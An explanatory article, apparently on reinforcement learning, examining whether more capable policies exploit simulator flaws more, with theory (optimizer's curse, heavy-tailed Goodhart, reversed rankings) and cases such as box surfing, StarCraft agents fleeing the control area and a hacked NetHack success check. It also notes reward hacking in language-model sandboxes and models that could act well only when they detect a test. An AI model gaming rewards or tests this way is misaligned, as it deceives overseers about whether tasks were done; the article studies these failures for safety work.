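# Do more capable policies exploit simulator flaws more, and what follows for safety training?

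## Simulators, flaws and exploits

Developers train many AI systems in simulators, which are programs that calculate the results of a system's actions so that nobody has to try them on a real robot, road or customer. Simulators are cheap and fast, but they are never exactly right. Sometimes a system in training finds one of these errors and exploits it to score well without doing the task its developers intended.

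One such case involves the Half Cheetah, a simulated running figure that researchers use as a standard test of learning methods. The figure earns reward for forward speed and normally learns to run. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used software to choose the learning method's settings, which human experts had previously chosen by hand. Some of the resulting agents cartwheeled instead of running. Each cartwheel added speed to the next, until in some runs the figure moved so fast that the physics program, MuJoCo, failed with an overflow error. The software-tuned agents earned about ten times the total reward of the hand-tuned ones. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that the behavior began with stumbling,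 because an agent that trips and flips over can turn the fall into a cartwheel.

The simulated cheetah's cartwheeling is harmless, but it raises two questions. The first is whether more capable systems exploit simulator errors more than weaker ones do. The second is whether the good behavior that models learn in safety training, much of which also takes place in artificial settings, becomes less dependable as the models improve.

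### Learning in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes a home robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

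What training pushes up is the return, the total reward over an attempt. For a policy π it is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is an average over chance events. The same policy has one return in the simulator and another in the situation that the simulator stands for. These are its simulated return and its true return, and training in a simulator works only on the simulated one.

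Simulators differ from reality for mostly mundane reasons, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, though real limbs bend and vibrate. To keep the calculation fast, they reduce the contact between two surfaces to a few points or springs. They also advance time in small steps, and the errors from those steps add up. Hardly any simulator models the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor delivers less force than the simulated one.

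Each of these is a simulator flaw, a point where the simulator's outcomes differ from those of the situation it stands for. An exploit is behavior that scores well because of a flaw and would not score well without it. A robot that walks a little slower on its real battery than it did in simulation is affected by a flaw but has not exploited it, because it still walks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

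The reality gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues instead reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, and call the difference in a policy's return, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the performance gap. This distinction helps with the question about capability because the mismatch stays the same when a stronger policy replaces a weaker one, while the performance gap depends on which states each policy visits. A flaw may not affect a policy that never comes near it. Exploits push the simulated return above the real one, but because the formula takes an absolute value, a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a performance gap, even if it exploits nothing.

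### What can serve as a simulator

Physics engines such as MuJoCo are the clearest examples of simulators, but whether something counts as a simulator depends on how people use it. The cheetah experiment had two. The agent planned its moves with a neural network that predicted what MuJoCo would do, and MuJoCo stood in for a physical machine. Lambert and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as a surrogate for real-world performance, which is what researchers want.

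Game code seldom models anything physical. In a racing or dungeon game, the true return is success at the game as a person would understand it. How to judge an exploit then depends largely on the researcher's purpose. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a win by loophole can be a good sign to someone comparing learning algorithms, since the algorithm found a new way to reach the stated objective, but not to someone who wants the task done.

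A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next, known as a learned simulator or world model. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model imitates the software tools and search results that another model is learning to use. Some of its worlds are fictional, with invented records and news articles, but agents trained only in those worlds still improved markedly at real searches. A simulator can therefore teach skills that are useful in the real world even if all its facts are wrong. People are harder to imitate than search engines. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated web pages, terminals and users for training language models, notes that real users are often vague, whereas simpler simulated users cooperate.

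Language models also learn in sandboxes, computing environments meant to confine what an agent's actions can affect. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model usually receives a task and a set of actions it may take, and an automatic grader scores the attempt. For coding, the grader is often a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of behavior. The code really runs, so there is no false physics to exploit, but the tests are only a stand-in for a person who needs the software to work. People who build these environments told Epoch AI that reward hacking, getting high reward by unintended means, was among their main worries.

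Nathan Lambert, one of the cheetah experimenters, argued in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, in the newsletter Interconnects, that the mismatch between simulator and reality gives robotics some protection, because the most exploitative behavior doesn't work on a physical machine. But for an agent that handles email or bank accounts, the simulator and the real setting are the same kind of environment, feedback comes at computer speed, and an exploit may work just as well after deployment.

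Safety training also uses simulated environments. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a method for building practice scenarios for agents that use software tools. Each scenario has a clean version with an ordinary task and an attacked version in which the environment contains a trap or the user has bad intentions. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent completed the harmless task, did the harmful thing, or refused or asked for confirmation. Developers build such scenarios because copying real software environments in full is expensive and hard to scale. Any sign that nothing is really at stake can be a flaw in a scenario, even if the software has no bugs, because a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, could learn to behave well only where such signs appear.

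### Reward faults and environment faults

Reward hacking can have two sources, according to Dharna and colleagues. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, and the agent follows the environment's rules but collects reward for something nobody wanted. Developers usually fix this by changing the reward. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. Developers then usually fix the bug or enforce a limit they had left unstated.

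One benchmark produced both a reward fault and an environment fault. In it, small armies fight each other in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, and one type of enemy has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let their shields recover, and shoot them down again. This is a reward fault, since regrowing shields are a normal part of the game. In other experiments, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in computer player then took over and fought fairly well, which raised the rewards. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify it as an environment fault. They add that they would have classified the same behavior as a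 reward fault if the researchers had instead penalized agents for letting the built-in player take over.

This classification is loose because it depends on which repair somebody happened to choose, and Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Sometimes developers apply both repairs. When hide-and-seek agents ran off into an endless playing field, developers put up walls and also added a penalty for leaving. The boundary is fuzzy because a reward has no meaning apart from the world in which an agent earns it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of specifying the task. The cheetah is also a borderline case, because its reward was based on speed without requiring it to run, and the simulated physics set no speed limit.

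Still, the distinction between simulator flaws and reward faults matters for two practical reasons. First, much of the experimental evidence on capability concerns reward faults. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings and compared the reward the agents trained on with the reward the designers really wanted. Results like these bear on simulator flaws only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close, since in both cases training raises a number that overstates what the agent has achieved. Second, the remedies differ. Randomly varying the friction of a simulated floor may stop a robot from relying on one wrong value for friction, but it doesn't fix a reward that gives points for shooting down the same shield twice.

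Environment faults also occur outside simulators. Krakovna and colleagues attribute them to a failure of abstraction, in which designers make a false assumption about the world, often without realizing they have made it. Their example is a system for directing real traffic whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

### What "exploits more" and "more capable" can mean

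The statement that a stronger policy "exploits more" can describe different results. Suppose a weak policy has a simulated return of 100 and a true return of 90, and a stronger policy scores 150 in the same simulator. If the stronger policy's true return is 110, the gap between simulated and true return has grown from 10 to 40, but the stronger policy is still better. If its true return is 70, the stronger policy is worse. "Exploits more" can also mean that exploits occur in a larger share of attempts. That share is a poor measure of the size of the loss, because an exploit may barely affect the task or ruin it completely. Which measure matters depends on the use. A robot maker will look at true return, while in safety training the share of attempts may matter more if even one harmful action is unacceptable, regardless of the average.

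"More capable" can also mean several things. Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the setting. They warn that larger models are not always more capable, so as a check they separately varied training length, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how much it could observe. To vary control, they rounded a car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps in a traffic simulation. To vary observation, they changed the rate of testing in a simulated epidemic.

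Like finer control, stronger search widens the range of behavior an agent can reach without necessarily enlarging its network. In the cheetah task, for example, one of Zhang and colleagues' tuning methods returned agents to an earlier state when their performance dropped, and these agents reliably learned to run fast. Another method let stumbling agents continue, and some of them went on to cartwheel. Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from NetHack, a dungeon game, in which the task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent whose measure of progress came from a language model succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, far better than earlier methods, but it did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success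 accepted the monster as the real Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that their agent explored more deeply.

The remaining sense of capability is higher general ability, which people usually have in mind when they compare language models by their scores on broad tests. It is the hardest to interpret, because a newer model tends to differ from an older one in size, data and training all at once. Higher general ability may also reduce exploitation. Some agents trained on videos of people playing Minecraft learned to trigger the reward for crafting a table through a glitch in the recipe menu, without making a usable table. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players craft such things constantly, did not learn the exploit. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that this version was already good enough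 at real crafting. An agent that can use a table to earn larger rewards later would give up those rewards by making a fake one.

Capability alone, in any sense of the word, does not determine how much a policy exploits simulator flaws. Lambert's *OpenAI's o3*, also in Interconnects, describes over-optimization as what happens when the optimizer is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. By that description, a better model in a better simulator might exploit flaws no more than before.

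Studies that seem to disagree have often varied capability in different ways and measured exploitation differently. Zhang and colleagues improved the search and recorded simulated return. They could not measure true return because their cheetah existed only in simulation. Pan and colleagues enlarged the network and recorded true return, which fell in five of their nine cases. Even a single experiment can support either side. In Pan and colleagues' version of River Raid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, agents were rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the ordinary game score served as the true reward. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which let them collect the survival reward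 without flying.

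## Why optimization in an imperfect simulator finds its errors

A policy's simulated return is its true return plus the simulator's error, and training optimizes only the sum. Training therefore keeps changes that raise the simulated return, whether they improve the policy at the task or only make the error more favorable. The policies with the highest simulated returns owe them partly to true performance and partly to simulator error, even if the learning method isn't designed to look for errors.

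Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. An analyst who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. In one of their examples (also given in *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum), three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average from a project worth zero. With 30 such projects, the highest estimate would average about 2. The disappointment shrinks when the true values lie far apart, because errors then seldom change which project has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler corrected some of the numbers for this result in their *Correction to* the paper (2007), but the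 pattern was the same.

### The simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought this reasoning to robotics. They assume that nobody knows the real robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so training uses k simulators in which these parameters take random values. Write ξ for one set of parameters and J(π, ξ) for the return of policy π in the simulator that has them. The average of J(π, ξ) over all possible ξ, written J(π), plays the part of the true return. Training sees only the average over the k simulators it has:

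Ĵ(π) = [ J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₖ) ] / k

The simulation optimization bias is

b = E[ max Ĵ(π) ] − max J(π)

where each maximum runs over all the policies available and E averages over random draws of the k simulators. In words, b is the best score that training can reach, on average, minus the best true return that any policy has.

The bias b cannot be negative. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return. Because π* is one of the candidates, the best score in every draw is at least as high as its score. The score of π* averages J(π*) over many draws, so the best score averages at least J(π*), which makes b zero or more. The bias is zero only if π* has the best score, or ties for it, in practically every draw.

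Suppose a robot's floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Policy A earns 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, while policy B earns 0 and 10, so both have a true return of 5. If training uses one randomly drawn floor, it always finds a policy that scores 10, so the bias b is 5. If it uses two, the best average score is 5 when the floors differ and 10 when they match. These cases are equally likely, so the expected best score is 7.5 and b falls to 2.5. Muratore and colleagues prove that adding simulators never increases the bias, which is one argument for domain randomization. They also use a related estimate to decide when to stop training.

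However, a larger set of policies can raise or lower the bias, because it can raise both terms in the formula. If the robot can also learn a policy that earns 12 on both floors, that policy always scores highest and b drops to zero.

The proof also assumes that reality is drawn at random from the same distribution as the simulators. Varying the friction doesn't help with a flaw that every version shares, such as the lack of a battery model in most robot simulators. A shared flaw can also make the task harder than it really is, so the winning policy may do better on the real robot than it did in training.

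### The best of n policies

Suppose that each policy has a true return V and a simulator error X, and that these are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A search tries n policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated return, V + X. Because V and X have the same distribution and the search selects only on their sum, each contributes half of the winner's simulated return on average. Half of the average gain from a stronger search, which tries more policies, is therefore error.

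| Policies tried | Winner's simulated return | Winner's true return | Winner's overestimate | Highest true return among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

(The entries are averages, rounded separately.)

Increasing the number of policies from 100 to 10,000 widens the gap between the winner's simulated and true return from 1.8 to 2.7, but the winner's true return also rises by 0.9. However, it falls further below the true return of the best available policy, with the shortfall growing from about 0.7 to about 1.1.

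In a better simulator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, true return makes up four fifths of the winner's score, and the best of 10,000 policies is overrated by about 0.9. That is half the overestimate for the best of 100 in the worse simulator.

Developers use this procedure, called best-of-n sampling, on language models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes its use with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. People judged the answers noticeably better even when an imperfect score was used to pick the best of only four, and picking the best of 64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning.

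The model above is a simplification because it draws n separate policies, whereas reinforcement learning changes one policy step by step. Readers raised this objection to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an Alignment Forum post about optimizing imperfect measures. One author replied that in experiments with reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, training and simple selection had overoptimized at about the same rate.

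### Errors with heavy tails

The true return keeps rising in the table because very large normal errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens when they are not so rare. They model strong optimization as a random pick among all policies whose score V + X is at least some threshold t, and then let t grow. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. If the error X is independent of V and heavy-tailed (strictly, a slightly stronger condition), and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

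E[ V | V + X ≥ t ] → E[V]  as t → ∞

The selected policy is then no better on average than one picked at random, despite its enormous score. If X is independent of V but has a tail that falls faster than every exponential, and V has no upper limit, the expected true return instead grows without limit.

The difference comes from how a sum is most likely to become large. Normal variables rarely take extreme values, and fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. A very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X. With heavy tails, a huge error is not much rarer than a large one, so a very high total most likely comes from a single huge error added to an ordinary true return. The forum post shows that the true return first rises as selection becomes stricter and later falls back.

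When an exploit has a fixed payoff, by contrast, more search can raise the selected policy's true return, then lower it, then raise it again. Suppose a simulator is exact except for one bug, which adds 100 points to the score of one policy in a thousand, and let true returns be normal with a standard deviation of 1 as before. A hundred policies usually include none that trigger the bug, and the selected policy's true return averages 2.3. Three thousand policies include about three that trigger it, one of which nearly always scores highest, and the average drops to 0.9. A million policies include about a thousand with the same bonus, so the one among them with the highest true return is selected, and the average rises to 3.2. This assumes that triggering the bug doesn't interfere with the task, as it did in River Raid, where the plane collected its survival reward by staying still.

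Keeping a policy close to its earlier behavior does not necessarily protect against heavy-tailed errors. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty from the score based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, but with a small probability c/t it produces a score above t. That adds at least about c to the average however large t is, while the penalty shrinks toward zero as t grows. An exploit can therefore dominate the average score and still be so rare that a sample of ordinary attempts would not include it.

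Whether real errors have such tails has to be tested. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two open reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, but those they found were so improbable under the starting model that the penalty for using them would have far exceeded the gain in reward. They couldn't search every sequence, and results from reward models may not carry over to physics engines. The cheetah whose speed grew until MuJoCo overflowed suggests that physics engines can make enormous errors, though a few such runs aren't enough to show how the errors are distributed.

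The assumption that V and X are independent is a more serious weakness. A reader of the forum post objected that a measure usually works well in the situations for which people chose it and breaks down elsewhere. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. One co-author of the post also acknowledged that, under independence, selection can achieve nothing but can't make the true return worse than average. A flaw can lead to a policy that damages the robot only if the error is connected with bad behavior.

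If a simulator's error depends on a policy's true return V, light tails don't guarantee that stronger selection keeps finding better policies, even if the simulator is right on average about policies of every quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for policies with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A score of 10 could come from a policy with V = 10, but it is vastly more likely to come from a middling policy with a large positive error. However strict the selection, the winner's expected true return never grows much beyond 1. If the error had the same spread for every policy, that expected return would grow without limit, so being exact about the best policies makes this simulator more harmful. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why earlier experiments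 found true quality falling under strong optimization, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

### Reversed rankings

All these results involve probabilities of errors. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, avoid such assumptions by asking only whether a simulator puts policies in the right order. Let T be the simulator and T′ the real environment, each of which gives the probability of every next state after every action. The pair is exploitable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

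J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

so that π is better in the simulator and π′ is better in reality. A simulator that overrates every policy by 50 points is not exploitable in this sense. Nor is one that exaggerates how much better some policies are than others, provided they really are better.

Their main theorem is that nearly every imperfect simulator has such a pair. The argument uses gradients. In a world with finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The return varies smoothly with these probabilities, and its gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest. Let g be the gradient of the simulated return at some policy and g′ the gradient of the true return.

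- If g and g′ point along different lines, some direction raises the simulated return and lowers the true one. A small step forward in that direction gives one policy and a small step backward gives another, and these two form a reversed pair.
- If g and g′ point in opposite directions, a step along g does the same.
- If g and g′ point the same way at every policy in some region, no small step produces a reversal. But each return is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities, and for such functions agreement throughout a small region extends to all policies. The simulator then ranks every pair correctly.

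The theorem therefore applies unless the simulator ranks all the policies correctly or all policies have the same return in one of the two environments. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open subset, meaning that at least one policy stays in the set after any sufficiently small change to its probabilities. The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, because the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best also contains an open subset.

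The theorem generalizes an earlier one about faulty rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some policy beats another under the first reward and loses to it under the second. They prove that on any policy set with an open subset, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant across the set. Their proof relies on a policy visiting the same states under either reward, which makes its return a weighted sum of visits. A faulty simulator changes the visits, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a new proof.

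Rewards and simulators differ when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for only the attic and bedroom is incomplete but safe by their definition, since it never ranks a worse choice of rooms strictly above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. They prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies that don't all visit the same states equally often, there is a different, non-constant reward that is unhackable. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that no such general guarantee holds for simulators.

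### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

A reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a margin. A simulator is ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε in the simulator and loses to it by more than ε in reality. They then prove that no such pair exists, whatever the set of policies, as long as the planning horizon is no longer than

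H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, measured in total reward. The simulator's error, δ, is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states after any single action. It runs from 0 for a perfect simulator to 1 for one that is completely wrong after at least one action. H is a limit on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount from the formula for return. The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the policy, and it is 100 when γ is 0.99.

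For ε = 1, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101, so a simulator must become a hundred times more accurate for planning to extend about ten times as far.

The proof bounds how far any one policy's simulated return can differ from its true return, and a two-state example shows that the bound can't be improved. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a pit, where it earns nothing forever. In the simulator, action A is safe and action B leads to the pit with probability δ, while in reality the two actions are swapped. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always choosing A has a simulated return of 11 and a true return of 10, and always choosing B has the reverse. With the same δ and a horizon of 100, always choosing A has a simulated return of 100 and a true return of about 50.

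Most simulators aren't wrong in such an unlucky way. Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed four small examples, each with a horizon of 10, and the guarantee was far too cautious in all four. For one simulator with δ = 0.81, the formula allowed for reversals of up to 8.79, but the largest was 0.66. Another simulator was more accurate, with δ = 0.64, but had a reversal of 4.35. The size of δ matters less than where the errors lie. The formula is also of little use for a simulator that is accurate nearly everywhere but has one serious bug, since that bug alone makes δ = 1 and brings H down to 1 + ε. By this measure, even a physics engine that places a limb a millimeter off has put all the probability on the wrong state.

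The general advice to plan less far ahead in a less accurate simulator is older. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when an agent estimates its model of the world from data, planning with a shortened horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true one. Their explanation resembles the best-of-n example: fewer policies could be optimal under a shorter horizon, so there are fewer chances that an error makes the wrong one look best. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the number of such policies by generating random decision problems until 5,000 in a row had produced no new optimal policy. The number grew gradually with the horizon, so shortening the horizon a little removes a few candidates without severely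 limiting the planner.

*HaM-World* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. It trained a simulator for four control tasks and then changed only how many steps ahead the planner looked. The best results came at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, the return was 9 to 86 percent lower than the usual six-step planner's on three of the four tasks. Looking further ahead is a kind of capability, and here too much of it reduced true return with the simulator held fixed. However, the planner sampled the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, and long plans are harder to search, so poor search may explain part of the drop.

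A simulator's prediction accuracy alone doesn't determine how well planning in it works. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of a learned simulator, and the one with the lowest error in predicting the next step was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so accuracy may not have been the cause.

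### From existence to discovery

None of these theorems implies that a learner will end up with the wrong member of a reversed pair. In the best-of-n example, a quarter of all pairs of policies are in the wrong order, yet picking the top scorer still works better the more policies one tries. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Many reversed pairs include a policy that is excellent in reality but scores badly in training, and a learner is unlikely to find that policy. For example, they don't expect a robot to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

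The gradient argument has the same limitation. Suppose a policy has just two adjustable numbers, the simulated return rises fastest along (1, 0), and the true return rises fastest along (0.995, 0.1), about six degrees away. A step along (1, −20) raises the simulated return and lowers the true one, as the proof requires, but it is nearly perpendicular to both gradients. Gradient-based training would instead step along (1, 0), which improves both returns. Training starts to do harm only where the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a learner will reach such a point.

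Capability enters the theorems only through the set of available policies. Enlarging that set can add reversed pairs but never remove them, and it can also add policies that are better in both the simulator and reality. Suppose a simulated robot has three possible gaits. Walking has a simulated return of 10 and a true return of 9, sliding by exploiting a physics bug has a simulated return of 12 and a true return of 2, and running has a simulated return of 20 and a true return of 18. A weak learner that finds only walking gets a true return of 9, a better one that discovers sliding gets 2, and one good enough to learn running gets 18. Walking and sliding are a reversed pair whichever gait the learner ends up with.

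## Exploits of physics engines, game code and rendered images

Researchers have documented many cases of learners finding simulator flaws. Several of the oldest come from artificial evolution, a search method that scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Like reinforcement learning, it optimizes only the simulated score.

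### Numerical errors

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published work in which he evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, built from simple blocks, and the small networks that drove their joints. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that some early swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the simulated water at unrealistic speeds.

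The cause was the program's way of calculating motion. It used Euler's method, which assumes that velocities and forces stay constant for a short time Δt, moves everything accordingly, and then recalculates. This is nearly right for slow movements, but errors build up when the motion changes quickly. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple example. Its energy should never change, but each step of Euler's method multiplies it by

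1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. At a thousand steps per second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second. Sims's creatures also had muscles and met resistance from the water, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but they show how rapid twitching could provide free energy when slow paddling provided almost none.

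Sims eventually used a simulator that estimated the error in each time step and adjusted the step's length accordingly. After the repairs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

A variable time step can introduce another flaw by making a simulator's accuracy depend on the design under test. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells, in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Some robots shrank over the generations to just a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The added energy made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and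 changed the formula for the time step.

Some numerical exploits take very little search to find. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A good solution had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it, the cable or the pilot. Some candidates produced forces too large for the program to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero and they received a perfect score. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

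Repairing one flaw may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next search found another arrangement with very low energy that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

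### Contact errors and hide-and-seek

Contact between objects is another common source of exploits. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, triggering an error that threw them into the air. In NERO, a video game in which players train robots, the robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls. Instead, they evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's engine and let them walk straight up the walls. The developers then had to work around the bug.

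The most detailed record of when such an exploit appears comes from a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents against each other. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. For the first 40 percent of the game, the seekers had to stay still and no agent received a reward. Six strategies appeared one after another during training.

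| Strategy | Team | Training episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | After box surfing |

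Box surfing depends on a shortcut in the movement code. The action for moving applies a force directly to the agent, even when it isn't touching the ground, and grabbing an object ties the agent to it. An agent can therefore stand on a box, grab it, and move it across a room, which a person couldn't do because they would have nothing outside the box to push against. This meant a seeker could bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box, grab it, and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

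Baker and colleagues counted box surfing as one of the six strategies, though they also listed it among the unwanted behaviors that better environments should prevent. The only remedy they describe came from the hiders, who learned to lock every box before building a shelter, but teams of one or two often ran out of time. The hiders also had their own exploits, such as pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders who ran away forever also carried a wall with them to hide behind.

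If capability is measured by training length, box surfing is a behavior of the more capable seekers. The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, and they would not have seen any surfing if they had stopped at 300 million episodes. But box surfing was of little use until the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, since a seeker with a free ramp could climb in. The gap of 270 million episodes therefore reflects both how hard box surfing was to learn and how long it took to become useful.

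The scale of training also mattered. The standard setup used 64,000 short stretches of play for each network update. OpenAI reported that with 8,000 or 16,000, agents never even learned to defend against ramps in the training they were given.

Agents also developed more strategies in more varied environments. When the walls and rooms changed at random from game to game, all six strategies appeared, even in one-on-one games with a fixed number and shape of boxes. Without walls, agents developed at most four, and only two in one-on-one games. Randomizing the layout therefore helped agents get far enough to discover box surfing. It could not have prevented the exploit, because every layout used the same movement code.

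### Boundaries and interfaces

Other flaws arise where two pieces of software interact. The StarCraft II agents, for example, left an area so that the game's built-in player would fight for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team saw rewards going up and thought the agents were learning to fight, until the team looked at what the agents were doing. Running out of an area is much easier to learn than coordinating several units in battle, so even a weak learner could find this exploit.

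In a 1997 university competition, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network trained by artificial evolution, could choose extremely distant squares, and it learned to do so at once. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match.

The Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies, contains a bug that went unnoticed for decades. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train networks on eight Atari games. One of their Q\*bert networks completed the first level and then kept jumping around, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on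 to the next level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000 and note that even the original developers, who had made a different version of the game, didn't know about the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain what caused the bug.

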